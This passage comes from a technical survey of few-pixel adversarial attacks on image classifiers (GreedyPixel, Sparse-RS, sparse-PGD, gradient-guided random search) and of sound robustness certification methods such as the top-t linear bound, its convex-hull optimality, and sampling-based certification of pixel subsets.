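(There is a catch in the measuring. F(S) allows all the pixels in S to take their worst values together, whereas most greedy attacks fix a pixel's value when they add it. To use the guarantee, one has to search again over the earlier pixels' values at each step.)

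Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, studied attacks that replace parts of a text. They proved that, under a simplifying assumption, the attacker's objective is submodular for some popular neural text classifiers, so greedy attacks on them have the 1 − 1/e guarantee. The proof doesn't carry over to image classifiers in general.

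A single ReLU is enough to break diminishing returns. If changing pixels pushes a ReLU's input up, and the ReLU lowers the margin, the first changes may do nothing until the input passes zero, and later ones then take full effect. This gives increasing returns. In the four-pixel network, for example, changing pixel c adds 0 on its own but 4 once pixel d has been changed. If the ReLU instead supports the correct class and the attacker pushes its input down, each change helps the attack until the output reaches zero, and further changes do nothing, which gives diminishing returns. An ordinary network contains ReLUs of both kinds, spread over many layers.

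Applying the guarantee without proving that it holds can certify a vulnerable network. If the weight on the c and d term is raised from 4 to 6 and M = 5, greedy search still picks a and b and lowers the margin by 3.5. For t = 2, the formula then limits any drop to 3.5/0.75, or about 4.67. This is less than M, so the network would be declared robust. But changing c and d lowers the margin by 6, to −1.

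We also can't test for submodularity on a given image without computing F for every set of t pixels, and those values would already give the answer. Sampling some sets can reveal a violation but can't rule one out. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured near-perfect additivity on sampled swaps, which is a reason to expect greedy search to do well on most images, but not a guarantee.

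### A fixed order: GreedyPixel

*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) ranks the pixels only once, by the total size of the margin's slopes over each pixel's channels, and then works down the list. At each pixel of a colour image, the attack tries the eight colours that have every channel at its lowest or highest permitted value. It keeps the best colour if that lowers the margin, and otherwise leaves the pixel unchanged.

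The attack is designed mainly for black-box use, where the attacker can run the target network and read its class scores but cannot access its gradients. The attacker therefore computes the ranking with a different network, called a surrogate. In white-box use, the attacker has the gradients and computes the ranking with the target network itself.

Wang and colleagues define three settings, all of which limit the number of network runs, or queries, rather than fixing a pixel budget. Two of them also limit how far each pixel can move, to 4/255 in the experiments. The third has no such limit and resembles a few-pixel attack. The maximum of 20,000 queries allows 2,500 pixels.

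This affects the paper's comparison with BruSLe, a few-pixel attack that had a fixed budget. On CIFAR-10, GreedyPixel succeeded on 100.0% of images and BruSLe on 98.7%. But BruSLe could change only 10 pixels, while GreedyPixel tried about 40, since it used 318 queries on average and each pixel takes eight. On an ImageNet network, GreedyPixel succeeded on 99.9% of images and BruSLe on 98.0%, but GreedyPixel tried about 120 pixels and BruSLe could change only 50. Wang and colleagues mention that BruSLe changes fewer pixels, and they are mainly interested in how visible the changes are. The success rates don't show which attack is stronger at equal t.

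Their convergence claims are also too strong. After one pass over the whole image, a single-pixel change may still lower the margin, although they state that none can. If pixel p matters only once pixel q has changed, and p comes earlier in the order, the pass rejects p, accepts q, and ends even though changing p would now lower the margin. Repeated passes also need not approach the global optimum, contrary to their claim. In the four-pixel network, the passes would stop at a margin of 0.25 even with no limit on the number of changed pixels, because changing c or d alone does not lower the margin. Changing all four pixels would lower it to −3.75.

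The ranking itself does help in their tests. On one ImageNet network, with changes of at most 4/255 and 20,000 queries, GreedyPixel succeeded on 54.9% of images when it took pixels in random order, 60.0% with a surrogate's ranking and 86.1% with a ranking from the target's own gradients. Gradients predict the effect of such small changes well, so we can't assume the same gain for pixels that move across their whole range.

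### Random swaps: Sparse-RS

Local search allows the attacker to take a choice back. It always keeps t pixels changed and tries to improve the set by exchanging some of its members. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, do this without any gradient:

1. Pick t pixels at random and set each channel at random to 0 or 1.
2. Restore some of the changed pixels, chosen at random, and change the same number of new ones to random extreme colours.
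3. Run the network. Keep the swap if the margin has fallen, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat until the attack succeeds or the queries run out, swapping fewer pixels at a time as the search goes on.

On the four-pixel network at M = 3.75, with new pixels always set to 1 and only one pixel swapped at a time, the search can begin at any of the six pairs. If it begins at {a, b}, it stays there because every swap raises the margin. From {a, c}, where the margin is 1.25, two swaps lower the margin, one leading to {a, b} and the other to {c, d}. Averaged over all six starts, the success rate is exactly one half. Ten independent runs would all miss the attack about once in a thousand times, while ordinary greedy search misses it every time.

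Swapping two pixels at once removes the trap, because the only double swap from {a, b} leads to {c, d}. This is a good reason to begin with large swaps. Croce and colleagues give a different reason, which is that large steps lower the margin quickly at first and small ones refine the result later.

On ImageNet, with t = 50 and 10,000 queries, Sparse-RS raised the error rate of one standard network to 98.2%. A version of JSMA that has full access to the gradients and changes the pixels where they are largest reached only 42.6%. Replacing the exact gradients with rough estimates from queries raised this to 49.6%, which suggests that exact gradients helped JSMA little. CornerSearch, which begins by trying all eight extreme colours at every pixel, reached 82.0% with 600,000 queries, though on 100 images instead of 500. With t = 150, Sparse-RS fooled the network on every image it had classified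 correctly, and half of those attacks needed at most 25 queries.

### Following the gradient: sparse-PGD and the ensemble

*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) instead relies on the gradient throughout. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack for small changes spread over a whole image. It takes a step along the gradient and then moves the result back into the permitted set. Sparse-PGD adapts it to few-pixel attacks by giving every pixel an adjustable weight and changing only the pixels with the largest weights. It takes gradient steps on these weights and on the pixels' colours, and redraws the weights when progress stalls.

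Sparse-PGD moves to each new candidate whether or not the margin has fallen. This makes it fast when the gradient accurately predicts how the margin will change, but the search can go wrong when that prediction is poor, as it often is for full pixel changes.

Zhong and Liu therefore combine their attack with a black-box one for evaluation. Sparse-AutoAttack runs two variants of sparse-PGD and then Sparse-RS, with up to 10,000 iterations each. Each attack runs only on images that the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts as broken if any attack succeeds. This has become the usual way to measure few-pixel robustness. An image that no attack breaks takes as much computation as 70,000 forward passes: 30,000 for each sparse-PGD run, because these need gradients, and 10,000 for Sparse-RS.

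### Gradient-guided Random Search

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tries to replace the ensemble with a single attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). GRS swaps pixels as Sparse-RS does and uses the gradient only to decide which swaps to try.

1. Start from t random pixels with random values, and compute the margin and the gradient.
2. Draw some changed pixels to restore, favouring those with a low drop score (the predicted loss to the attacker from restoring them).
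3. Draw equally many unchanged pixels, favouring those with a high add score, and set each to the extreme colour that the signs of the gradient indicate.
4. Run the network on the result. Keep the swap only if the margin has fallen.
5. After a rejected swap, don't propose any of the same pixels again until some other swap has succeeded.

To favour pixels by score, the attack rescales the scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then draws pixels with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the rescaled score and T is the temperature. For new pixels T is 4, so a pixel four standard deviations above the mean is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. For restored pixels T is 1, so a pixel with the same rescaled score is 55 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. The drop score gets more weight because it was more reliable on the ImageNet networks.

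Following the add score more closely made the attack weaker. On two robust ImageNet networks, with 50 pixels, lowering that temperature from 4 to 1 raised the share of images left unbroken from 7.4% to 13.0% on one and from 7.8% to 11.0% on the other. A few pixels had such extreme scores that at T = 2 or below, the search was effectively choosing among one to three pixels out of about 50,000. The gradient doesn't change until a swap succeeds, so without step 5 the search would keep drawing the same few pixels.

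The rule in step 4 matters more than any of this, as a calculation in the paper shows. Suppose an image has 1,024 pixels, of which 50 are helpful, and an attack with t = 20 succeeds once its set contains ten helpful pixels. Suppose also that the gradient carries no information and every helpful pixel lowers the margin by the same amount.

A search that accepts every swap moves between sets chosen without regard to which pixels help, and each set has at most about a 1 in 70 million chance of containing ten helpful pixels. If the search keeps only improvements, it collects ten in about 300 steps on average, which is the sum of the average waits for each one. With no helpful pixels in the set, a random swap adds one with probability 50/1,004, so the average wait is 20 steps. With nine in the set, a swap must add one of the 41 remaining helpful pixels and restore one of the 11 unhelpful ones.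 The probability of this is (41/1,004) × (11/20), so the average wait is 45 steps.

The model is favourable to local search because it assumes that pixel effects add up exactly, which rules out pairs like {c, d} and the traps they create.

### How the attacks compare

The same paper compared these attacks on the 17 networks where it had measured the gradient scores. It used between 1,000 and 2,000 test images per network and tuned GRS on other images. The main attacks each had 10,000 iterations. The budget was 5 or 10 pixels on the standard CIFAR-10 network, 20 on the other CIFAR-10 networks, and 50 on ImageNet, with some extra runs at 20 and 100. The paper re-checked every success with a fresh run of the network.

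As already mentioned, GreedyPixel could change only the top t pixels in these runs, which it ranked with the target's own gradients.

The table gives robust accuracy, in per cent, for seven of the 18 main settings. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack. For sparse-PGD, the table shows the better of the two variants.

| Network | t | GreedyPixel | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Ensemble | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
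| CIFAR-10, standard | 5 | 61.1 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, robust (Gowal) | 20 | 49.3 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10, robust (Sehwag, second version) | 20 | 58.4 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sparse-PGD | 20 | 73.5 | 75.0 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 34.8 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sparse-PGD, variant | 20 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
| ImageNet, standard | 50 | 42.2 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
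| ImageNet, robust transformer | 50 | 58.6 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

(The names in brackets are those of the researchers who trained the networks.)

Testing the Gowal network with GreedyPixel alone would suggest that about half of all images survive a 20-pixel attack. GRS shows that this estimate is at least 44.7 percentage points too high.

The two networks trained against sparse-PGD appeared in the earlier example of failed attacks, where they withstood a gradient attack far better than they withstood a random search. Their training made them resistant to the attack used in training, but much less resistant to other changes of 20 pixels. On the first network, the two sparse-PGD runs added almost nothing to the ensemble's result.

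GRS was significantly stronger than the whole ensemble in eight of the 18 settings, significantly weaker in one (the Sehwag network in the table), and not significantly different in nine. It takes less than half as much computation as a full run of the ensemble. In timed runs on three CIFAR-10 networks, it was 3.7 to 5 times as fast as the members of the ensemble run in full. These results come from the paper that presents GRS, so independent tests would be useful. GRS can't be used where the attacker has no gradients.

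Even the strongest attack misses vulnerable images. Over all the CIFAR-10 settings, GRS broke 455 images that the ensemble missed, and the ensemble broke 263 that GRS missed. On the Gowal network, counting an image as broken if either attack succeeded lowered robust accuracy from 4.6% to 3.8%. Running a slightly simpler version of GRS twice, from different random starts, lowered it from 4.3% to 3.3%. More attacks or restarts could lower robust accuracy further but can't raise it, and the results don't establish how far it would fall.

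### The effect of accepting only improvements

The paper then removed parts of GRS one at a time. Accepting every swap did by far the most damage:

| Network | t | GRS: robust accuracy (%) | Accepting every swap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 5 | 6.0 | 17.5 |
| CIFAR-10, robust (Gowal) | 20 | 4.6 | 26.1 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sparse-PGD, variant | 20 | 58.0 | 87.2 |
| ImageNet, standard | 50 | 3.3 | 27.3 |
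| ImageNet, robust transformer | 50 | 26.4 | 43.7 |

The gradient's contribution was much smaller. In five CIFAR-10 settings, with the simpler version of GRS as the baseline, choosing the swapped pixels uniformly at random left 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points more images unbroken. Choosing the new pixels' colours at random left 0.9 to 2.5 points more. For someone building an attack, checking each change against the true margin is therefore a higher priority than improving the pixel ranking.

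The gradient was misleading on both networks trained against sparse-PGD, yet on one of them GRS beat Sparse-RS by 3.4 points and was weaker when its choices didn't use the gradient. The paper leaves this result unexplained.

### Pairing a ranked search with a lower bound

All these attacks can only lower the estimate of robustness. In 2018, Ruan and colleagues made an early attempt to use one ranking for both a lower and an upper bound on robustness. For each image, their method maintains both bounds while it looks for the largest number of pixels that an attacker can change without ever altering the label.

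The method starts at t = 1 and sorts all sets of t pixels by the drop in confidence that each can cause. For the upper bound, it applies the changes cumulatively in that order until the label changes. This usually alters more pixels than necessary, so it then restores the redundant ones. For the lower bound, if even the set with the largest drop doesn't change the label, the method marks the image as safe for t changed pixels and moves on to t + 1.

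Restoring redundant pixels can find attacks that greedy search misses. In the four-pixel network at M = 3.75, setting all four pixels to 1 gives a margin of −3.75. Restoring a raises it to −1.25, and restoring b as well raises it to −0.25, so the label is still wrong. Restoring c or d too would undo the attack, so the search stops at the vulnerable pair {c, d}. On a real network, the same procedure ends with a set in which restoring any single pixel would undo the attack, though a smaller attack may still exist.

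The bounds were often close in practice. Ruan and colleagues shrank 5,300 MNIST images to 14 × 14 pixels and estimated the average safe number as the midpoint between the bounds. The estimate was 1.97 after the first round and 2.1 at the end. When they used the first round alone to attack a CIFAR-10 network, it changed 2.62 pixels on average, fewer than any of the five methods they compared it with.

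The lower bound takes far more computation than the attack, because the ranking has to include every set of t pixels. The experiments tested four values per pixel, which at t = 3 means 79 million network runs for one 14 × 14 image and 5.1 billion for a full-sized MNIST image. The published experiments stopped at t = 3 for the small images and t = 2 for the full-sized ones.

Its guarantee also depends on how the network behaves between the four pixel values that the method tests. Ruan and colleagues assume that the network is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output changes by at most K times the change in the input. With a grid spacing of 0.25, a pixel can be 0.125 away from the nearest tested value. If K is 4, the true minimum confidence for a single pixel could be 0.5 below the lowest one measured. This error shrinks as the grid gets finer, but the label check doesn't subtract it,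 so a "safe" verdict at a spacing of 0.25 doesn't prove that the network is robust for all pixel values.

The proof of the lower bound has a second gap. It assumes that if any set of t pixels can change the label, the set with the largest drop in confidence can change it too. The earlier example with two rival classes shows that this can fail. Ranking the sets by their lowest margin would fix this gap, and subtracting a proven bound on the grid error would fix the first. The lower bound would then be sound, but the method would still have to examine every set of t pixels.

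## Turning a pixel ranking into a sound bound

No search can prove that an image is robust, so a proof needs a verifier. Giving the verifier only the hundred highest-scoring pixels saves computation, but certifying that block doesn't prove the whole image robust, because lower-ranked pixels might still change the answer.

The four-pixel network, whose margin is M − 2.5a − b − 4·max(0, c + d − 1), is a counterexample. Pixels c and d tie for last in the ranking, so keeping the top three may produce the block {a, b, c}. At M = 3.75 the verifier correctly certifies this block, with a lowest margin of 0.25. But the block leaves out d, and the pair {c, d} is vulnerable.

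On an MNIST image with t = 4, a certificate for the top 100 pixels covers only 0.025% of the possible four-pixel sets. Because these sets come from the ranking rather than a random sample, they don't support a statistical estimate about the rest.

### When it is safe to leave a pixel out

Excluding pixels can be sound, but it takes a second proof. Suppose a verifier has shown that the margin never falls below m while only the block's pixels vary. Suppose we also have a number e_i for every pixel i outside the block, such that restoring pixel i to its original value raises the margin by at most e_i, starting from any image in the few-pixel ball. The two together cover the whole ball:

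1. Take any image in the ball and restore its changed pixels outside the block, one at a time. Each restoration reduces the number of changed pixels, so the image stays in the ball and e_i applies.
2. The resulting image differs from the original only inside the block, so its margin is at least m.
3. There were at most t restorations, so the margin of the first image was at least m minus the t largest values of e_i.

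If the result is above zero, the classifier is robust.

An importance score can't replace e_i, because it measures the pixel's effect at only one image. Pixel d has a score of 0 at the original image, but when c and d are both 1, restoring d raises the margin by 4, so e_d must be at least 4. At M = 3.75, m is only 0.25, and the proof correctly fails. At M = 8, m is 4.5, and excluding d is sound.

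We can't find e_i by measuring, since that would mean trying every image in the ball. Linear bound propagation avoids this by producing a function that accounts for all the pixels at once.

### The top-t bound

Suppose we have a linear function L of the pixels that never exceeds the margin anywhere in the few-pixel ball. If L multiplies a pixel's value by w, and the pixel's present value is x, between 0 and 1, then changing that pixel can lower L by at most

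max(−w(1 − x), w·x).

This is the pixel's contribution. It has the same formula as the gradient score, but with w in place of the margin's slope. The ranking can be used in a proof because L is a lower bound on the margin throughout the ball, whereas the gradient describes the margin at only one image.

1. In a linear function, the effect of changing one pixel doesn't depend on the others, so the total drop in L is the sum of the separate drops.
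2. An attacker can change at most t pixels, so the total drop is at most the sum of the t largest contributions.
3. The attacker can reach this total by moving each of those t pixels to the extreme value that lowers L. The sum is therefore the exact worst case for L.
4. The margin is never below L, so the lowest margin in the ball is at least the value of L at the original image minus the t largest contributions.

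The result of step 4 is the top-t bound. If it is above zero for every rival class, the classifier is robust.

Greedy selection works here because a linear function has neither increasing nor diminishing returns, so the t pixels with the largest separate effects also have the largest joint effect. Greedy search failed on the margin because pixels c and d had increasing returns. The proof also covers pixels outside the top t, since swapping one in for a chosen pixel can't lower L further.

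For the four-pixel network with t = 2, the line above the ReLU is (c + d)/2, as it was for the block {c, d}. Substituting it gives

L = M − 2.5a − b − 2c − 2d.

The contributions are 2.5, 1, 2 and 2. Pixels c and d had gradient scores of 0, but the line divides their joint effect of 4 equally between them. The two largest contributions add up to 4.5, so the bound is M − 4.5.

At M = 3.75 the bound is −0.75, so the verifier returns "unknown", and an attack does exist. At M = 4.25 the bound is −0.25 and the verifier again returns "unknown", although the network is robust, with a true lowest margin of 0.25. The network is robust whenever M is above 4, but the bound can certify it only when M is above 4.5.

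The worst image for L sets a and c to 1. One run of the network is enough to check whether this image is an attack. At M = 4.25 it isn't, because its real margin is 1.75. This doesn't rule out other attacks, since the worst image for L need not be the worst image for the network. At M = 3.75, for example, the same image has a margin of 1.25, so it isn't an attack, but there is a real attack that uses c and d.

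### Colour channels and pixel ranges

The idea predates its use in dedicated few-pixel verifiers. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen trace it to two papers from 2020: Chiang and colleagues' *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, on attacks confined to a small region of the image, and Xu and colleagues' *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen say that both versions assume single-channel images with values between 0 and 1. Their own version, published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, removes both restrictions.

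For a colour image, each pixel's contribution is the sum of the largest drops in L that its channels can cause, and the pixels are ranked by this sum. If red, green and blue can lower L by 2.4, 0.3 and 1, as in the earlier scoring example, the pixel's contribution is 3.7.

Ranking the channels separately would be unsound when the budget counts pixels. With t = 1, the formula would deduct only the 2.4 from red, but an attacker who repaints the pixel can lower L by 3.7. Deducting the 3t largest channel effects would restore soundness, but these may come from up to 3t different pixels, so the bound would be looser than necessary.

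The range of pixel values matters just as much. Many networks take standardised inputs, made by subtracting an average from each value and dividing the result by a measure of spread. If this puts black at −0.4 and white at 2.8, a black pixel can rise by 3.2, but a formula that assumes an upper limit of 1 allows a rise of only 1.4.

Deng and colleagues found this error in auto_LiRPA, the software that implements Xu and colleagues' method. The program certified some images as robust even though other tools had already found attacks on them within the budget. Its few-pixel calculation assumed values between 0 and 1, regardless of the limits the user supplied. Because code can contain such errors even when the mathematics is sound, as it was here, it is worth testing any verifier against a few known attacks before relying on its certificates.

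### Using the bound inside the network

The top-t formula can also supply the limits on each ReLU's input that linear bound propagation needs. The upper limit is the linear upper bound on the ReLU's input plus the t largest increases that single pixels can cause. The lower limit is the linear lower bound minus the t largest decreases.

This can make a large difference. For example, suppose a ReLU's input is the sum of ten pixels minus 3, all ten pixels are black, and t = 2. Two changed pixels can raise the input to at most −1, so the ReLU always outputs 0 and needs no approximation. If all ten pixels could change, the input would range from −3 to 7, and the line bounding the ReLU from above would be 0.7 times the sum of the pixels. With a weight of −4 on the ReLU's output in the margin, each pixel would have a contribution of 2.8. Applying the top-t formula only at the end would therefore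 deduct 5.6 for two pixels that can't affect the margin.

Deng and colleagues prove that the method remains sound when it uses the top-t formula at every layer. The lines are valid for any image that keeps every ReLU's input within its computed limits, whatever set the image comes from. The program uses the set of permitted images only to compute those limits. Since the top-t formula gives limits that hold for the whole few-pixel ball, the layer-by-layer induction described earlier works as it does for a box.

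The resulting function L may exceed the margin outside the ball. In the ten-pixel example, changing four pixels raises the ReLU's output to 1 and lowers the margin by 4, but L doesn't change. Deducting two more contributions from the L computed for t = 2 therefore doesn't give a valid certificate for t = 4. The larger budget requires recomputing the limits.

### The convex hull of the few-pixel ball

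Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's main theorem shows that describing the few-pixel ball more accurately cannot improve the bound in the step that minimises L.

A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The few-pixel ball isn't convex. With t = 2 in the four-pixel network, it contains the image with a and b at 1 and the image with c and d at 1, but not their average, which changes all four pixels to 0.5. The ball's convex hull is the smallest convex set that contains it, and consists of all weighted averages of images in the ball.

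Each pixel's change is measured as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction. A pixel at 0.2 can rise by 0.8 or fall by 0.2, so brightening it to 0.6 and darkening it to 0.1 both give a fraction of one half. A colour pixel's fraction is the largest among its channels. By the theorem, the hull consists of exactly those images whose values lie in the permitted range and whose fractions add up to at most t.

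Every image in the ball meets this condition, since it has at most t changed pixels and none can have a fraction above 1. The set that the condition defines is convex, so it also contains the hull. It remains to show that the set contains nothing more. For a greyscale image, the argument runs as follows:

1. A closed, bounded convex set is the hull of its corners, meaning the points that aren't midpoints of two other points in the set. So it is enough to show that every corner lies in the few-pixel ball.
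2. Suppose a corner has a pixel whose fraction is strictly between 0 and 1, and the fractions add up to less than t. Moving that pixel slightly up or slightly down stays within the set. The supposed corner is the midpoint of the two new images, which is a contradiction.
3. Suppose instead that the fractions add up to exactly t. Because t is a whole number, a second pixel must also have a fraction strictly between 0 and 1. Raising one fraction slightly while lowering the other by the same amount keeps the total at t, and so does the reverse. The supposed corner is again a midpoint.
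4. At a corner, then, every fraction is 0 or 1. They add up to at most t, so at most t pixels have changed and the corner is in the ball.

A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull, because its value at a weighted average of points is the weighted average of its values at those points. The top-t bound is therefore the exact minimum of L over the ball's convex hull. Any other convex set that contains the ball also contains this hull, so it can't give a higher minimum. The remaining error comes from the lines that bound the ReLUs, and this error caused the "unknown" answer at M = 4.25.

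### Why a set of almost the same size gives a worse bound

The hull is the part of a larger shape that lies within the permitted pixel range. If we keep the condition that the fractions add up to at most t but drop the limit on each pixel, we get what Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen call an L1-like polytope. (The L1 distance between two images is the sum of the differences between their pixel values. If every original pixel is in the middle of its range, the polytope is an ordinary L1 ball after rescaling.) There are then three sets over which a verifier might minimise L, and each gives a different deduction:

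| Set of images | Deduction from L | Four-pixel network, t = 2 | Certifies when M is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box, all pixels free | Sum of all contributions | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| L1-like polytope | t times the largest contribution | 5 | 5 |
| Convex hull, or the few-pixel ball itself | Sum of the t largest contributions | 4.5 | 4.5 |

All three bounds are sound because each set contains the ball. The top-t deduction is never larger than either of the other two, and which of those two is larger depends on the case. In an example from the same paper, a neuron has a value of 3.95 on the original image, and three pixels can lower it by 1.4, 3 and 11.55. With t = 2, the lower limit is −10.6 over the hull, −12 over the box and −19.15 over the polytope. The polytope gives the loosest limit here because it deducts 11.55 twice, although only one pixel can lower the value by that much.

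Comparing volumes gives a different ranking, in which the polytope seems an almost perfect substitute for the hull and the box seems useless. With k pixels, the polytope's volume is t^k/k! times that of the box. The hull's share of the box is the probability that k random numbers between 0 and 1 add up to at most t. For 20 pixels and t = 2, the polytope is only 0.002% larger than the hull, while the hull fills less than a trillionth of the box.

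Volume is a poor guide to the bound because a linear function reaches its minimum at a corner. The polytope's corners are long, thin spikes, where one pixel uses the whole budget and moves t times as far as its range allows. In the four-pixel network, the polytope includes an "image" with a = 2, which lowers L by 5. With 20 pixels and t = 2, each pixel's spike contains only about a millionth of the polytope's volume, but it determines the bound whenever that pixel's contribution is much larger than the others.

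Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen compared the three bounds on blocks of up to 200 pixels, with budgets t from 1 to 6. They used one image for each of three networks and drew 500 random blocks of each size. The top-t bound never certified a smaller share of blocks than the box bound, and often certified more, especially for small t or large blocks. It also did much better than the polytope for t above 1, while at t = 1 the two formulas are identical. For t above 4, even the box bound beat the polytope.

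The top-t bound does better on large blocks because it ignores changes to more than t pixels, and those changes can make an ordinary block certificate fail. In the four-pixel network at M = 5, the block {a, c, d} still fails as a box, but its top-t bound with t = 2 is 0.5, which certifies every pair in the block.

### How far the bound gets on its own

The most direct test applies the bound once to a whole image, letting the attacker choose from all its pixels. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen ran this test at t = 1 on the first 100 test images for each of eight networks, after a complete verifier had established which images were robust. Fashion-MNIST consists of greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. A "hardened" network is one trained against small changes spread over the whole image.

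| Network | Robust images | Certified by the top-t bound alone |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, hardened | 97 | 94 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 95 | 36 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, hardened | 93 | 57 |
| MNIST, medium convolutional, hardened | 94 | 43 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 94 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional, hardened | 75 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, medium convolutional, hardened | 83 | 0 |
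| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, hardened | 61 | 0 |

Across all eight networks, the bound certified 230 of 692 robust images, about a third. It nearly matched the complete verifier on the fully connected network but certified no images on four of the others. These failures matter because they occur at t = 1, the fewest pixels an attack can change. They are a small loss in practice, since at t = 1 one could also run a verifier on each of the 784 pixels in turn.

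The bound usually gets worse as t grows, because it deducts more contributions and because each contribution can increase as the limits on the ReLUs' inputs get wider. Both happen in the four-pixel network at M = 4.25. With t = 1, the ReLU's input can't exceed 0, so pixels c and d contribute nothing and the bound is exact, at 1.75. With t = 2, c and d contribute 2 each and the bound falls to −0.25, while the true lowest margin falls only to 0.25.

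Deng and colleagues describe the bound as too loose on its own for large budgets on real networks, but they don't report success rates for each t. The results at t = 1 give little reason to expect whole-image certificates for five or six pixels on ordinary convolutional networks.

Convolutional networks are harder partly because each neuron in an early layer sees only a small window of the image. Deng and colleagues point out that the contributions to such a neuron are concentrated on a few pixels, so an attacker who can change only a few pixels may still control most of them. Suppose all the pixels that affect a neuron contribute equally. With t = 5, the attacker controls 5 of the 9 pixels in a 3 × 3 window, and the top-t formula deducts 56% of what the box formula would. For a neuron connected to all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, it deducts only 0.6%. Knowing that few pixels can change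 therefore helps much less in the early layers of a convolutional network, and depth loosens the bound further.

The bound is far more useful on blocks. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen added it to CoVerD, a complete verifier from 2024 that certifies blocks and splits those it can't settle. Computing the bound took about as long as computing the box bound, so certifying larger blocks saved time overall. They tested each network at the largest budget in CoVerD's earlier evaluation, with a limit of five hours per image on eight GPUs, and ran every case three times. On robust images, the new version was 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast as the original, depending on the network, with a geometric mean of 3.16.

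Based on the times for individual MNIST images, the largest speedup was 7.07 times, on the small convolutional network without hardening at t = 5. This ratio excludes three images for which the original CoVerD ran out of time in every run. The new version proved all three robust, in average times of 73 to 127 minutes, so the ratio understates the improvement. The speedup was much smaller on the large MNIST network at t = 3, where the slowest image took about 217 minutes instead of 251.

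Results improved little for vulnerable images, and some took longer. On the fully connected network at t = 4, the average time to find an attack on one image rose from under 3 minutes to about 11 minutes. A better lower bound helps dismiss safe blocks but can't certify a block that contains an attack.

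## Certifying a random sample of pixel subsets

When the top-t bound leaves an image undecided, one can still certify smaller blocks of pixels, but there may be too many to certify them all. A common compromise is to certify a random sample and draw statistical conclusions about the rest. The strength of these conclusions depends heavily on the size of the blocks.

### The procedure

1. Fix the network, the image, the budget t, the block size k, the number of blocks n and an error rate α, usually 5%.
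2. Draw n blocks independently, so that each draw is equally likely to give any set of k pixels.
3. Run a sound verifier on each block. Count only proofs as successes. A timeout or an "unknown" counts as a failure.
4. Report the share of blocks certified, with an exact binomial limit.

The usual limit is the Clopper–Pearson limit. Suppose the verifier would certify a share p of all possible blocks. The number it certifies in a random sample of n blocks then has the same distribution as the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, defines the lower limit as the smallest p for which the probability of certifying at least as many blocks as observed is above α. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) writes such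 limits as quantiles of the beta distribution, which standard statistics packages can compute. If the verifier certifies x of the n sampled blocks, the one-sided lower limit is the α quantile of the beta distribution with parameters x and n − x + 1.

If the verifier certifies all n sampled blocks, the formula for the lower limit on p simplifies to α^(1/n), because the probability of n successes is p^n. The upper limit on the share of blocks that the verifier would fail to certify is then 1 − α^(1/n), which is about 3/n for α = 5%.

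"95% confidence" means that the procedure gives a wrong limit in at most 5% of repeated samples, not that the limit from one particular sample has a 95% probability of being right. The procedure's actual error rate is often below 5%, because a sample of n blocks has only n + 1 possible counts and the limit can't be adjusted finely enough to make the rate exactly 5%. Voráček makes it exact by using a random number in the calculation, but two people who each certified 10,000 blocks out of 10,000 could then report upper limits of 0.0003 and 0.00007. The ordinary limit seems easier to defend for a safety claim.

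### Failed blocks and the choice of block size

Like any "unknown" result, a failed certification doesn't show that an attack exists. Shapira and colleagues give an example from a fully connected MNIST network with t = 4. Their verifier certified 94.05% of randomly drawn 34-pixel blocks and 65.85% of 41-pixel blocks. They then proved the image robust, so none of the failed blocks contained a four-pixel attack. The true vulnerability rate was zero, even though about 6% of the smaller blocks and 34% of the larger ones failed certification.

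Larger blocks fail more often but cover more sets when they succeed. A random block of k pixels contains a given set of t pixels with probability C(k, t)/C(v, t), where v is the number of pixels in the image. For t = 4 and v = 784, this gives:

| Block size k | Four-pixel sets inside one block | Chance that 10,000 random blocks include a given set |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.00006% |
| 20 | 4,845 | 0.3% |
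| 34 | 46,376 | 2.9% |
| 50 | 230,300 | 14% |
| 99 | 3,764,376 | 91% |

In the example from Shapira and colleagues, a run of the verifier took about 16 milliseconds on a 34-pixel block and 17 on a 41-pixel block. The larger block contains more than twice as many four-pixel sets, so although it fails more often, each run settles about 67,000 sets on average, compared with 44,000 for the smaller block. This makes 41 the better size for settling as many sets as possible. But if the conclusion depends on every block passing, both sizes are too large, because a third of the 41-pixel blocks fail and some of the 34-pixel blocks do too.

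A tighter verifier, such as the top-t bound, eases the trade-off. (Deng and colleagues also sample pixel sets to measure success rates, but only to plan a full proof.)

### Ten thousand certified sets of four pixels

The simplest version sets k = t and samples the t-pixel sets directly. Suppose the verifier certifies all 10,000 four-pixel sets sampled at random from a 784-pixel image. The 95% upper limit on the share of four-pixel sets it would fail to certify is then about 0.0003. Because the verifier is sound, the same limit applies to the share of sets that are vulnerable.

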